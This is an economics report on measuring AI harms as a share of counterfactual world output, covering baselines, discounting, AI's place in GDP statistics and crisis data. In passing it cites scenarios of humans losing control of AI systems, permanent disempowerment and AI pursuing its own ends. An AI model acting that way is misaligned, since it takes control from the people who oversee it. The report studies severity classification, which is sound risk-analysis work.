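# Growth-adjusted economic loss as a way to tell severe, catastrophic and existential AI harms apart

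## The question, the terms and a first example

Growth-adjusted economic loss measures the damage an event does to an economy. It is the difference between what the economy would have produced without the event and what it did produce, as a percentage of the first figure. Economists and insurers already describe pandemics, wars and financial crises in roughly this way. The question here is whether the same percentage can sort the harms AI might cause into three classes: severe, catastrophic and existential. The distinction matters in practice because, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, people can learn from a disaster they recover from and respond better the next time, whereas an existential disaster leaves no next time, so all the effort has to come beforehand.

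### Output, baseline and loss

World output, or world GDP, is the market value of everything the world produces in a year. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts it at $111.3 trillion for 2025, though the World Bank figure it relies on may describe 2024. Because output counts only market value, it leaves out unpaid work, such as raising children or nursing a parent at home, and any wellbeing that people don't pay for. It also leaves out wealth, because it is a flow. Destroying a city therefore lowers output only by the goods and services the city no longer produces, and rebuilding the city raises output again.

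The baseline path is the course the economy would have taken without the harm. Nobody ever observes it. Analysts estimate it, usually by extending a growth forecast from before the event, and the growth-adjusted loss for a given year is then

growth-adjusted loss = (baseline output − actual output) ÷ baseline output

When a harm lasts longer than a year, the cumulative loss is the sum of the yearly gaps, measured here in years of output. A 10% gap lasting five years adds up to about half a year of output.

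### A harm that does not show in the growth figures

Suppose that world output would have grown by 20% in some future year, but an AI-caused harm removes 15% of what that year would have produced. Actual output is then 1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02 times the previous year's. Statistical offices would report growth of about 2%, a little lower than usual, even though Stix and colleagues use a 15% loss for a disruption the size of the Great Depression. If output was $111.3 trillion the year before, it would have reached $133.6 trillion without the harm. Actual output is $113.5 trillion, which is about $2 trillion more than the year before but about $20 trillion less than it would have been.

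With baseline growth of 3%, the same harm leaves output at 1.03 × 0.85 = 0.8755 of its starting level, a fall of about 12%. A fall that large is clearly serious even without adjusting for growth.

In general, if the baseline growth rate is *g* and the loss is *L*, measured growth is (1 + *g*)(1 − *L*) − 1. Output falls below the previous year's only when *L* is larger than *g* ÷ (1 + *g*). The faster the underlying growth, the larger the harm that can pass without a recession:

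| Baseline growth in the year | Measured growth after a 15% loss | Largest loss that causes no fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −12.45% | 2.9% |
| 10% | −6.5% | 9.1% |
| 20% | +2.0% | 16.7% |
| 30% | +10.5% | 23.1% |

The world economy has never grown at anything like the rates in the lower two rows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* gives 3.5% a year as the historical average. The 30% row matches the definition of "explosive" growth in two studies of AI-driven growth, by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. At that rate, the economy doubles every two to three years. The Foundation's essay treats both studies as useful thought experiments with limited methods, so the dramatic version of the example rests on a forecast that many people reject.

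The modest version would slow economic growth without reversing it. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has estimated with Cambridge researchers that a cyber attack on a major financial payment system would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Spread evenly, that is $0.7 trillion a year, or well under 1% of world output. An economy growing at 3% would still grow by more than 2%. The attack would appear in the headline growth rate only as a mild slowdown, which could have many other causes.

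### The three classes

A severe harm is great damage that is limited in reach and from which recovery is expected, such as a long blackout across one region. A catastrophic harm is damage on a national to global scale from which humanity could still recover. Civilisation recovered from the examples Grey and Segerie cite: the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

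Discussions of the existential class usually start with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one "that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". An existential harm occurs when that potential is destroyed, either by human extinction or by the permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. The second kind is important for an economic measure because it includes futures in which many people are still alive. Grey and Segerie's examples include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove.

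Writers on AI use the word "catastrophic" in two senses. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a wide sense, in which a catastrophic risk is any risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and existential risk is a subset. Grey and Segerie use a narrow sense, in which a catastrophe is geographically widespread and affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery, which distinguishes it from an existential harm. Two people can therefore agree that a scenario is "catastrophic" when only one of them means that humanity survives it. This report uses the narrow sense from here on, because in the wide sense there is no boundary between catastrophic and existential harms to look for.

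Lloyd's uses "severe" differently in the glossary for its disaster scenarios. There, "major", "severe" and "extreme" are three strengths of the same event, such as a mild, a middling and a very bad pandemic. The glossary has no existential level, and a pandemic that Lloyd's calls "severe" could well be a catastrophic harm in this report's terms.

### Near relatives under other names

There appears to be no established measure called growth-adjusted economic loss. *Catastronomics* (Kelly, 2014), a presentation from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, is the origin of the calculation, or at least a clear early statement of it. It defines "GDP@Risk" as the cumulative loss of global GDP over the first five years after a catastrophe, relative to what forecasters expected, and gives a percentage version called "GDP@RP". Lloyd's uses nearly the same measure, "economic loss percentage", which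 is the five-year loss divided by five-year baseline GDP. Neither source attaches the percentage to the three classes above. This report examines that step, which combines disaster economics with the philosophy of existential risk.

Growth-adjusted economic loss is easy to confuse with the International Monetary Fund's "GDP at risk", which estimates how poor growth could be in the coming year. The IMF's measure isn't tied to a particular harm and doesn't compare GDP with a counterfactual path. According to Money and Banking's *GDP at Risk* (2017), the IMF's global figure moved between +3.59% and −14.53% over a 25-year period.

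The Cambridge term GDP@Risk has also changed meaning. In the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Global Risk Outlook 2020* (2019), it is a probability-weighted average, so a rare disaster contributes only a small part of the damage it would do. Lloyd's (2024) puts the five-year cost of a future pandemic at $13.6 trillion if it happens, and at $396 billion when weighted by probability, which implies a probability of about 3%. The loss if the event happens is the right figure for classifying harms, with probability listed in a separate column, because a low probability does not make an extinction less severe.

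The closest proposal for AI harms comes from Stix and colleagues. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic impact. They used that estimate as a proxy for both severity (how many people the event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). They drew three classes from the resulting plot. "Deviation" covers minor events, "bounded" loss of control covers great but containable damage, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent, maximal events such as extinction. Their estimates are in dollars and are not adjusted for growth. They concede that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy, and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives.

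Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define a similar measure that doesn't use money. Their baseline is the value, by human preferences, of the course the world would take if nobody deployed the AI agent. An agent that leaves things worse than this has done harm, but the harm could be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase. So they add a second reference point, the value of a world whose condition bears no relation to what people want, and grade an outcome by how far it falls from the first point towards the second. An agent whose outcome reaches the second point has undone the benefits of past human effort. Growth-adjusted loss also has two reference points, though cruder ones, with the baseline path at 0% and an economy that produces nothing at 100%.

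### The case for the measure

AI does most of its damage through other hazards. The 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues kept fall into seven groups, including engineered pandemics, war, failures of critical infrastructure and the manipulation of people. A count of deaths would rank the pandemics sensibly but capture almost none of the harm from a frozen payment system, and a count of compromised computers would miss most of the harm from a pandemic. Lost output covers both kinds of harm. When Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) presented the GDP@Risk metric, Daniel Ralph, academic director of the Cambridge centre, argued that it lets analysts combine threats that are merely costly, such as a market collapse, with threats that kill. Kelly could therefore compare a geopolitical conflict ($16.8 trillion), a pandemic ($6.8 trillion) and a cyber catastrophe ($2.9 trillion) with the financial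 crisis of 2007–12 ($18.1 trillion). By this measure, the imagined conflict is about as large as that crisis, which most adults remember.

The measure can also be checked. Governments publish national accounts every quarter, and anyone can compare them with a forecast from before the event. That baseline is still an estimate, but publishing it lets readers find mistakes, which they cannot do when a panel of experts simply rates a harm "high". For example, Cambridge Judge Business School's COVID-19 projections report a 2019 GDP of $69.2 trillion for 19 leading economies and a baseline totalling $507 trillion over the following five years. If both figures covered the same 19 economies, those economies would have had to grow by about 13% a year. Presumably the second figure covers more countries.

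The last advantage of adjusting for growth is that the thresholds between classes keep their meaning over time. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies reported a 3% rise in its dollar total for 2020 and gave economic growth as one cause, since there was more output to lose. Kelly re-priced the 2007–12 crisis as if it had struck in 2014, and the loss rose from $18.1 trillion to $19.7 trillion although nothing about the crisis had changed. A fixed dollar line between classes, of the kind that some laws and government risk assessments contain, therefore equals a smaller share of output each year, and less severe events cross it. Correcting the line for inflation is not enough, because the economy also grows in real terms. If AI brought growth of 30% a year, the share of output that the line represents would halve in under three years. A threshold set as a share of baseline output avoids this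 problem, because losing 15% of what the world would have produced is comparably severe in 2026 and in 2050.

### Two questions

None of this establishes that the percentage sorts harms correctly, and the two boundaries pose rather different problems.

Growth-adjusted loss has an advantage in separating severe harms from catastrophic ones, because people can recover from both and the two differ mainly in scale. It is less clear where to draw the line between them, and whether a world total reflects damage that is enormous for the people it falls on. Lloyd's estimates that the worst pandemic it models would cost $41.7 trillion over five years, or 6.4% of global GDP. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but 6.4% looks small beside the 15% loss in a depression.

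Growth-adjusted economic loss seems less promising as a way to separate catastrophic harms from existential ones. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, observed in a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026) that recovery is possible from the shocks economists measure as output losses, a feature so familiar that they rarely name it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) goes further and argues that existential catastrophe is a set of endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment) rather than a very large amount of damage.

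Stix and colleagues built a logarithmic scale of economic loss that runs from 0 at one dollar to 100 at $550 trillion, which is about five years of world output and is where the extinction scenarios sit. A loss the size of the Great Depression, $16.7 trillion, scores 90. They looked for a numerical definition of existential catastrophe in the literature, found none, and drew their upper boundary for illustration only. They left permanent disempowerment out of scope as too uncertain. It may be the hardest case for an economic measure, since a world in which people have lost all say over their future could go on producing more every year.

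## Choosing the path the economy would have taken

Growth-adjusted loss depends as much on the baseline, the path the economy would have taken, as on the harm. For most disasters the baseline is fairly safe to estimate. An earthquake is unrelated to how fast the economy was growing before it struck, so analysts can use a forecast from the previous year. With AI, the technology that causes the harm may also have caused much of the growth. In that case, a baseline that leaves out only the harm is a richer economy than one that leaves out the AI as well.

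### Four candidate baselines

The trend before the event is the easiest baseline to obtain, and Kelly's GDP@Risk uses it. Because the forecasts behind it predate the event, nobody can adjust them afterwards to make the harm look larger or smaller. But a forecast made before AI sped up growth leaves out AI's contribution, and one made in the middle of a boom may assume that the boom would have lasted. A harm that builds up over ten years will also have lowered the trend by the time anyone tries to measure that trend.

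A world without AI is the natural comparison for asking whether humanity should have built it at all. This comparison sets all of AI's benefits against all of its harms, so the gains from a new drug can offset the losses from a cyber attack. A world without AI also gets harder to estimate every year. Once AI has been part of most jobs for two decades, nobody can say with any confidence what those jobs would have produced without it.

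A third candidate keeps the same AI and removes only the harm. People reason this way about most accidents. They compare a car crash with the same journey completed safely, not with a world that never had cars. This seems the right comparison for a single event, such as one attack on a payment system. It is less clearly right when the danger and the benefit come from the same feature. If an AI system is productive because it acts without supervision, and does damage for the same reason, there may have been no way to build the same AI without the harm.

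The last candidate is the best achievable development of AI. It would count waste that the other three miss, such as a cure that exists but reaches few patients because one company controls it. Marklund and colleagues note that theoretical work on AI often measures performance against the best case, but object that an agent can fall short of it and still do good. A second objection is that nobody knows how good the best case is, so a more optimistic analyst would calculate a larger loss for the same outcome.

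### When half the economy disappears

Suppose output grows 3% a year without AI and 10% a year with it. After ten years, an AI-caused harm halves output. If output starts at 1, it reaches 2.594 just before the harm and falls to 1.297 after it.

| Baseline path | Output in year ten without the harm | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (3% growth) | 1.344 | 3.5% |
| Same AI, no harm (10% growth) | 2.594 | 50% |
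| Best achievable AI (if that meant 15% growth) | 4.046 | 68% |

The trend before the event matches the first row if the forecast was made at the start of the decade, and the second row if it was made just before the harm. A 3.5% loss is roughly one year of ordinary growth. A 50% loss is more than three times the 15% that Stix and colleagues give for the Great Depression. Although the harm is the same, any reasonable set of cut-offs would put these two losses in different classes.

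If AI has made the economy *k* times as large as it would otherwise have been, and a harm removes a share *L* of it, the loss against the no-AI path is 1 − *k*(1 − *L*). This is zero or negative when *L* is at most 1 − 1/*k*. With these growth rates, AI doubles the economy relative to the no-AI path after about ten and a half years. From then on, a harm that halved output would not count as a loss.

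For classifying an event, the 50% figure is much closer to what happened than the 3.5% figure, because output has just fallen by 45% from the previous year. The 3.5% figure has some merit, since people still produce 30% more than they did ten years earlier, when they presumably managed to feed and house themselves. But measuring the loss against the no-AI path assumes that they can return to their earlier way of life. An economy that has reorganised itself around AI cannot simply go back to its old methods, because firms have scrapped the old machines and workers have lost the old skills.

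### A pause that looks like a depression

The path with AI has the opposite problem. Suppose governments halt AI development for two years, and growth drops from 10% to 3% during the halt. Output ends at 1.03² = 1.061 times its starting level instead of 1.10² = 1.21 times. This leaves it 12.3% below the AI path, and the gap remains until the economy catches up. The gap is close to the Great Depression's 15%, and a third year would widen it to 17.9%. But output still rises by 6% over the two years, and nobody needs to become poorer.

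Real estimates of the cost of caution have the same form. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, compares two imagined futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. AI only assists people in "Tool World", while in "Agent World" AI systems can replace workers and researchers and can multiply as computing power gets cheaper. On average across 1,000 simulations, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's. With Agent World as the baseline, keeping AI as a tool would count as a loss of about 72%, even though Tool World grows by 2% a year throughout and ends slightly richer than a world without AI. The report also estimates that if AI agents could start to multiply one year earlier, the gain in the median simulation would be worth 60% of a year's output, or about 5% for each month, with later output discounted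 at 8% a year.

One reply is that a gain people never had is different from a loss they suffer. This distinction matches how most people judge blame and hardship. A worker who misses a raise, for example, is in a different position from one whose pay is cut. But forgoing a gain can also cause people to suffer a loss. If the pause delays a medicine by two years, some patients die who would have lived.

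A pure loss measure cannot distinguish a pause from a disaster, whatever the moral weight of the difference. Suppose a second economy grew by 10% a year for two years and then lost 12.3% of its output in a disaster. Both it and the paused economy would now stand at 1.061 times their starting output, and both would otherwise have reached 1.21 times, so their growth-adjusted loss at that date is the same.

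A test that counts a loss as inflicted only if output fell from its earlier level would separate these two economies, but it fails when growth is fast, since output can then rise despite a large loss. Changing the baseline to the no-AI path doesn't help either. The pause then shows no loss, as it should on this view, but the halved economy shows a loss of only 3.5%.

The missing step is to decide, before measuring the loss, whether an event is a harm or a choice about how fast to proceed with AI. If a single event is a harm, the best baseline is the path the economy would have taken with the same AI but without that harm. A deliberate pause has a cost that a government should weigh, but it does not belong in the same class as pandemics and wars. The distinction is harder to draw if an AI accident frightens governments into a two-year halt. The 12.3% loss then results from both the accident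 and their response, and an analyst should report the direct damage and the cost of the halt separately.

The comparison also tends to overstate the economic loss from a pause. Sytsma assumes that developers have made autonomous AI safe, and states this as a limitation. People who favour a pause usually do so because they doubt this assumption. If going ahead carried a 25% chance of a lasting 50% fall in output, and a pause eliminated that chance, expected output would be about equal on the two paths.

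### Baseline and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues address the same problem more carefully by using two reference points. Their setting contains a designer, an AI agent and an environment that moves from one state to the next. Each state has a reward based on the designer's preferences. The value of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. All the values in their definition are expectations formed before deployment.

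The baseline value assumes that nobody deploys the agent. It starts from the world as it is when the agent becomes available, with everything that earlier generations built, and includes the improvements that people would go on making. The baseline for a new AI system in 2030 would presumably still contain the AI of 2029.

The second point, the orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events that is statistically unrelated to what the designer wants. Many would fit that description, so the definition picks the one with the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Suppose a player of the computer game Minecraft has spent years building a city, in a world of a billion cells that can each hold one of 440 types of block. One very short program fills every cell at random and another leaves every cell empty, and both destroy the city. But such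 a short program is very unlikely to produce a city that the player would detest, which Marklund and colleagues illustrate with buildings shaped like giant spiders. They use this middle ground instead of the worst case because they have in mind an AI that is indifferent to people, not one that sets out to hurt them.

If *B* is the baseline value, *O* the orthogonal value and *V* the value to expect with the agent, then

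degree of catastrophe = (*B* − *V*) ÷ (*B* − *O*)

The degree is 0 at the baseline value and 1 at the orthogonal value. The formula only makes sense if *B* is larger than *O*. The paper says this should hold in realistic cases but does not prove it for all of them.

The paper works this out for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid with one good cell and one bad cell. Rewards are highest near the good cell and lowest near the bad one. Past human effort has already brought the world close to the good cell, and further effort tends to bring it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the good starting position and 3.7 the expected improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a position chosen without regard to the two cells is as likely to be near one as the other. An agent with an expected value of 3.9 would therefore have a degree of 0.5.

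This fixes two of the problems above. Not deploying a new agent has a degree of zero by definition, so it can never count as a catastrophe. Because the scale uses units of preference, an agent that took all decisions away from people could score badly no matter how much the economy produced.

The definition excludes the gains that the AI might have brought, but it includes the progress that people would have made without it. An agent that froze the toy world in its starting position would therefore have a value of 4.1, and hence a degree of about 0.47, though it had destroyed nothing. Counting that progress seems defensible, since an agent that stopped all human progress forever would have taken something from people, but it is a moral choice.

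The definition also grades an agent's whole deployment rather than a single event. In the halved economy, nine years of extra output would count in the agent's favour, and the overall degree could well be below zero. Because the values are expectations, a large chance of prosperity could also outweigh a small chance of extinction. Classifying a harm, given that it happens, requires applying the two reference points to that outcome alone, which the paper does not do.

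Economic data cannot supply either value, because both depend on what people want, which Marklund and colleagues assume even the designer cannot fully write down in the time available. National accounts capture only part of what people want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls GDP "a production account, not a theory of value", since it does not measure whether the resulting state of the world is worth keeping or who benefits from it. Zero output is also a poor proxy for the orthogonal value. The randomly filled Minecraft world would have no output, while AI systems trading with one another for their own purposes could produce a great deal, yet the two worlds might be equally worthless to people.

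### How far the growth scenarios differ

If the comparison is with an economy that has the same AI but not the harm, we still have to estimate how fast that economy would have grown. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. In its model, people and machines perform many tasks, and output depends mainly on how many of those tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how much it raises productivity on each. By 2030, AI has affected 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme scenario, where it more than doubles productivity on the affected tasks.

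The last column below is an added calculation, which assumes that some harm leaves US output at 105 in 2030, compared with 100 in 2024.

| Scenario | Output in 2030 without the harm (2024 = 100) | Above the no-AI path | Loss if output is 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 112.7 | – | 6.8% |
| Modest | 114.5 | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Substantial | 122.1 | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Extreme | 149.3 | 32.4% | 29.7% |

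The same outcome can equal less than half a Great Depression or almost two, depending on which scenario is the baseline. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none can be ruled out at present. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and fed the answers into the model, but the results don't settle the choice. The median answer implied output 8.6% above the no-AI path, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 3% to 19%. Even within the extreme scenario, the figure of 32.4% drops to 21.3% or rises to 43.3% depending on how easily the economy can add capital such as data centres. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which suits this purpose because a baseline path is supposed to exclude the harm.

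The spread grows over longer periods. Sytsma finds average growth of 1.8% a year with no AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. A few simulations with explosive growth raise the Agent World average a lot, and its median is 4.6%. If a harm in 2045 pushed Agent World down to the level of Tool World, the loss would be 72% measured against the average path but about 40% against the path with median growth. The most influential input is the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma lets it vary by a factor of a thousand and calls it "highly speculative". Tool World grows faster than Agent World in about 2% of the simulations.

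These figures make the no-AI path look even less suitable for classifying events. In the extreme scenario for 2030, a harm could remove 24% of US output before output fell below that path. In the average Agent World of 2045, it could remove about 73%.

The spread matters most when forecasting a harm as an amount of money or a level of output. It matters less when the harm is known to remove a certain share, because a 15% loss is 15% of any baseline. It also matters less after the event, because statisticians then know how large the economy had become and only have to estimate what would have come next. Even then, if output stands still for five years after a harm, the estimated gap at the end is about 14% assuming growth would have been 3% a year, and 38% assuming it would have been 10%. A single percentage for a lasting harm is therefore misleading. It is better to give the loss under a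 slow and a fast baseline, state the growth rate for each, and treat the class as uncertain if the two results fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

### AI output missing from the GDP statistics

The examples so far have assumed that measured output is accurate. In 2026, some commentators discussed the claim that official GDP misses most of the growth in AI. The figures come from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a working paper that the Bank of Canada published as staff research. Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much AI computing the United States does from the electricity that data centres use, value it at the rental price of AI chips, and adjust for quality. The price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94% a year, so each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier.

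Korinek and McKelvey define "AI GDP" as the value that AI computation creates, minus the cost of inputs such as electricity and human labour. In 2025 it was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It had grown by about 145% in a year at current prices. They estimate that, adjusted for quality, it grew by about 2,600% in 2024 and slightly more in 2025. Official statistics show little of this growth, partly because businesses buy much of the AI as an input to other products, so it drops out of the final total, partly because prices fall almost as fast as quality rises, and partly because many people use AI services for free.

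The 2,600% figure is easy to misread. In 2023 prices, the adjusted figure for 2025 is $31 trillion, roughly the size of the entire American economy, but nobody thinks that official statistics have missed that much output. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a blog post on the research, explains that the adjustment covers the quality of what firms supply, not what the improvement is worth to buyers, who may care little about extra speed and power beyond a certain point. Korinek and McKelvey concede much of this. Their paper gives an upper bound by assuming that all the quality gains passed directly into final products, which would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They worry about a future in which AI replaces human labour across the economy, and do not claim that the error is large enough today to change the headline figures much.

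Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs had calculated that AI infrastructure added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that AI is hard to isolate because the national accounts record it within broader categories such as software and IT equipment. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who work at the agency that compiles US GDP, write that little is known about the production of AI and its effect on the economy.

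Because of the gap in the data, a loss estimate will miss some harms. If every AI service in the United States went down for a year, the missing AI GDP would be around $250 billion, less than 1% of American output. The failures of businesses that depend on AI would add to that, but what people lost from free services would not be counted. The gap can also make a loss appear where none occurred. Suppose an analyst draws the baseline from quality-adjusted figures that show 7% growth, but takes actual output from official figures that show 3%. After five years, output would appear to be 17% below the baseline, a larger loss than the Great Depression, although nothing bad had happened. This example uses the upper bound of 4 points for the difference in growth rates, so a real discrepancy would probably be smaller. The analyst can avoid this error by taking both paths from the same set of accounts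 and recalculating the baseline whenever the statisticians change their method.

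## Calculating the loss over time

The examples so far have mostly compared output with the baseline at a single date, but many harms last for years, and some never end. To rank them, an analyst has to combine the losses over time into one figure, which depends heavily on how many years it covers and how much weight it gives to later ones.

### The formula

Call the last year before the harm year 0. Let *B*ₜ be baseline output and *Y*ₜ actual output *t* years later. Then

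cumulative loss = [(*B*₁ − *Y*₁) ÷ (1 + *r*) + (*B*₂ − *Y*₂) ÷ (1 + *r*)² + … + (*B*ₙ − *Y*ₙ) ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ] ÷ *B*₀

The horizon *n* is the number of years in the sum. The discount rate *r* is the yearly rate at which later losses count for less than present ones. Dividing by *B*₀ expresses the loss in years of output, so a result of 1 means the harm cost as much as the economy produced in the year before the harm.

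If the baseline grows at a steady rate *g*, and *L*ₜ is the growth-adjusted loss in year *t*, the formula becomes

cumulative loss = *L*₁*q* + *L*₂*q*² + … + *L*ₙ*q*ⁿ, where *q* = (1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

Because of growth, the same percentage loss is a larger amount of money in a later year, but discounting gives that money less weight. When *r* equals *g*, the two effects cancel, so *q* is 1 and the cumulative loss is the sum of the yearly percentages.

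Economists discount future losses because people prefer to have things sooner, later generations will probably be richer and miss a given sum less, and an unrelated event may make the loss irrelevant in the meantime. At Sytsma's discount rate of 8% a year, a dollar lost in 20 years counts as 21 cents today, compared with 67 cents at 2%.

The horizon matters just as much. Kelly and Lloyd's both use five years, which is short enough to forecast with some confidence and to check afterwards. A 15% gap lasting three years adds up to 0.45 years of output. Lloyd's divides losses by five years' output, which would make this one 9%.

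A cumulative figure doesn't show how the loss is spread over the period. An economy that loses 45% of its output in one year and then recovers has the same cumulative loss as one that runs 9% below its baseline for five years, but many people in the first economy might go hungry before it recovers. Analysts should therefore report the largest yearly loss alongside the cumulative loss.

### A slump, a level loss and a growth loss

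Suppose the baseline grows by 3% a year and the discount rate is also 3%. Compare a slump that removes 15% of output for three years before a full recovery, a level loss that keeps output 2% below the baseline for good, and a growth loss that lowers growth from 3% to 2.5% for good. The cumulative losses, in years of output, are:

| Horizon | Slump: 15% for three years | Level loss: 2% for good | Growth loss: half a point for good |
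|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 years | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 25 years | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 50 years | 0.45 | 1.00 | 5.73 |
| 100 years | 0.45 | 2.00 | 21.0 |

Over five years, the horizon of GDP@Risk, the slump is by far the worst of the three. The growth loss overtakes it after about 13 years, and the level loss does so after about 22. Over a century, the slump is the mildest, and the growth loss is almost 50 times as large.

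The ranking therefore depends on the horizon, and neither the shortest nor the longest horizon in the table is obviously the right one. People would lose jobs and homes in the slump but might never notice the growth loss. After 100 years of 2.5% growth, their descendants would produce almost 12 times as much as they did, but about 39% less than in the baseline, where output would have grown to 19 times its starting level.

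### The value of a permanent loss

One way to avoid choosing a horizon is to let the sum run forever. If a harm permanently removes a share *x* of output, the cumulative loss is *x* times the endless series *S* = *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … Multiplying *S* by *q* gives the same series without its first term, so *qS* = *S* − *q*, and therefore *S* = *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). Substituting for *q* gives

value of a permanent loss = *x*(1 + *g*) ÷ (*r* − *g*), or roughly *x* ÷ (*r* − *g*) years of output

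With 3% growth and a 5% discount rate, a permanent 2% loss is worth about one year of output, more than twice as much as the slump. The permanent loss is worth two years at a discount rate of 4% and four years at 3.5%. At 8%, the permanent loss and the slump are each worth about 0.41 years. At any higher rate, the slump is worse over every horizon.

The loss from a permanent fall in growth is even more sensitive to the discount rate. If growth drops by *d*, the loss is roughly *d* ÷ [(*r* − *g*)(*r* − *g* + *d*)] years of output. For the half-point growth loss, that is about ten years at a discount rate of 5% and about two years at 8%.

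### Growth above the discount rate

These results hold only when the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. Otherwise, the sum grows without limit. If the two rates are equal, a permanent 2% loss adds 0.02 years of output every year, and if growth is higher, each year adds more than the year before.

When growth equals or exceeds the discount rate, any permanent loss adds up to infinity over endless time, so even a tiny one outranks any temporary collapse. If the two rates are equal, losing half of all output for ten years amounts to five years of output, and losing 0.01% of output forever takes 50,000 years to reach the same total. With growth of 10% and a discount rate of 5%, the smaller loss matches the collapse in about 172 years. An endless sum also cannot distinguish a permanent 1% loss from extinction, which ends output altogether, because both losses are infinite.

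Fast AI-driven growth makes this case more likely because it narrows or reverses the gap between *r* and *g*. At Sytsma's discount rate of 8%, a permanent 2% loss is worth about a third of a year of output in an economy growing 1.8% a year, his average without AI. It is worth almost a year of output in Agent World, where growth averages 5.8%. If growth stayed at 10% forever, the discounted loss would be infinite.

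Economists have a standard reply, which is that faster growth should raise the discount rate. The textbook version is the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *p* + *ηg*

Here *p* is the rate at which people value wellbeing less merely because it comes later, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person, which in this example equals output growth. *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *η* = 1, and a quarter as much if *η* = 2. The next table gives the approximate value of a permanent 2% loss when *p* is 2%, the rate Bilal and Känzig (2024) use in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*.

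| *η* | 3% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years of output | No limit |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 0.4 years | 0.17 years |

So if *η* is at least 1, the problem disappears, and above 1 faster growth makes the permanent loss smaller. Climate economists mostly choose values between 1 and 2. But the rule assumes that most people get richer as output grows. If most of the income from AI went to a few owners, a typical person in 2060 might miss a dollar as much as a typical person does today, and there would be little reason to discount that person's losses more because output had grown. The rule also fits small losses better than large ones. A harm that halves output leaves people much poorer than in the baseline, so each further dollar they lose matters more.

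Another reply is that very fast growth cannot last forever. Suppose growth is 10% for 20 years and 3% after that, with a discount rate of 5%. A permanent 2% loss is then worth 3.3 years of output, which is finite but still three times what it would be with 3% growth throughout.

An analyst can also count losses only up to a fixed horizon. The cutoff is arbitrary, as the slump and the growth loss showed, but the total is always finite and readers can see which years are left out. To sort harms, I'd calculate the loss over two horizons, such as 5 and 50 years, because a harm that ranks higher over the longer one does much of its damage in later years.

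### Whether output returns to its old path

Much of the evidence on whether a harm resembles the slump or the level loss comes from banking crises. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, cover 164 crises from 1970 to 2025, including some borderline cases. For each crisis, they fit a smooth trend to up to 20 years of earlier output and extend it at its own growth rate. They add up the gaps between trend and actual output over the crisis year and the next three, without discounting, and divide the total by one year's trend output. The median loss is 31.75% in high-income countries and 10.80% in the rest, or 0.32 and 0.11 years of output in the units used here.

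Laeven and Valencia warn that the crises did not necessarily cause all the losses that occurred around them. Several of the crises new to this edition followed the fall in oil prices that began in 2014, which would have hurt an oil exporter even if its banks had been sound. The size of the loss also depends on how one estimates the trend, although their earlier work found that the ranking of crises stays much the same when the trend is based on different years. That is only partly reassuring here, because a cut-off between classes applies to the size of a loss, not its rank.

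Four years is too short to see whether output recovers. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, followed output after crises in 190 countries and found that, on average, it stayed below its earlier path. The lasting loss was about 5% after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10% after a banking crisis, and 15% when both happened together. Output rebounded partly after civil wars but not significantly after financial crises. If a 10% loss is permanent, the loss summed over four years is 0.4 years of output. With growth of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, the present value of the full loss is about five years of output, so the four-year sum leaves out more than nine-tenths of it.

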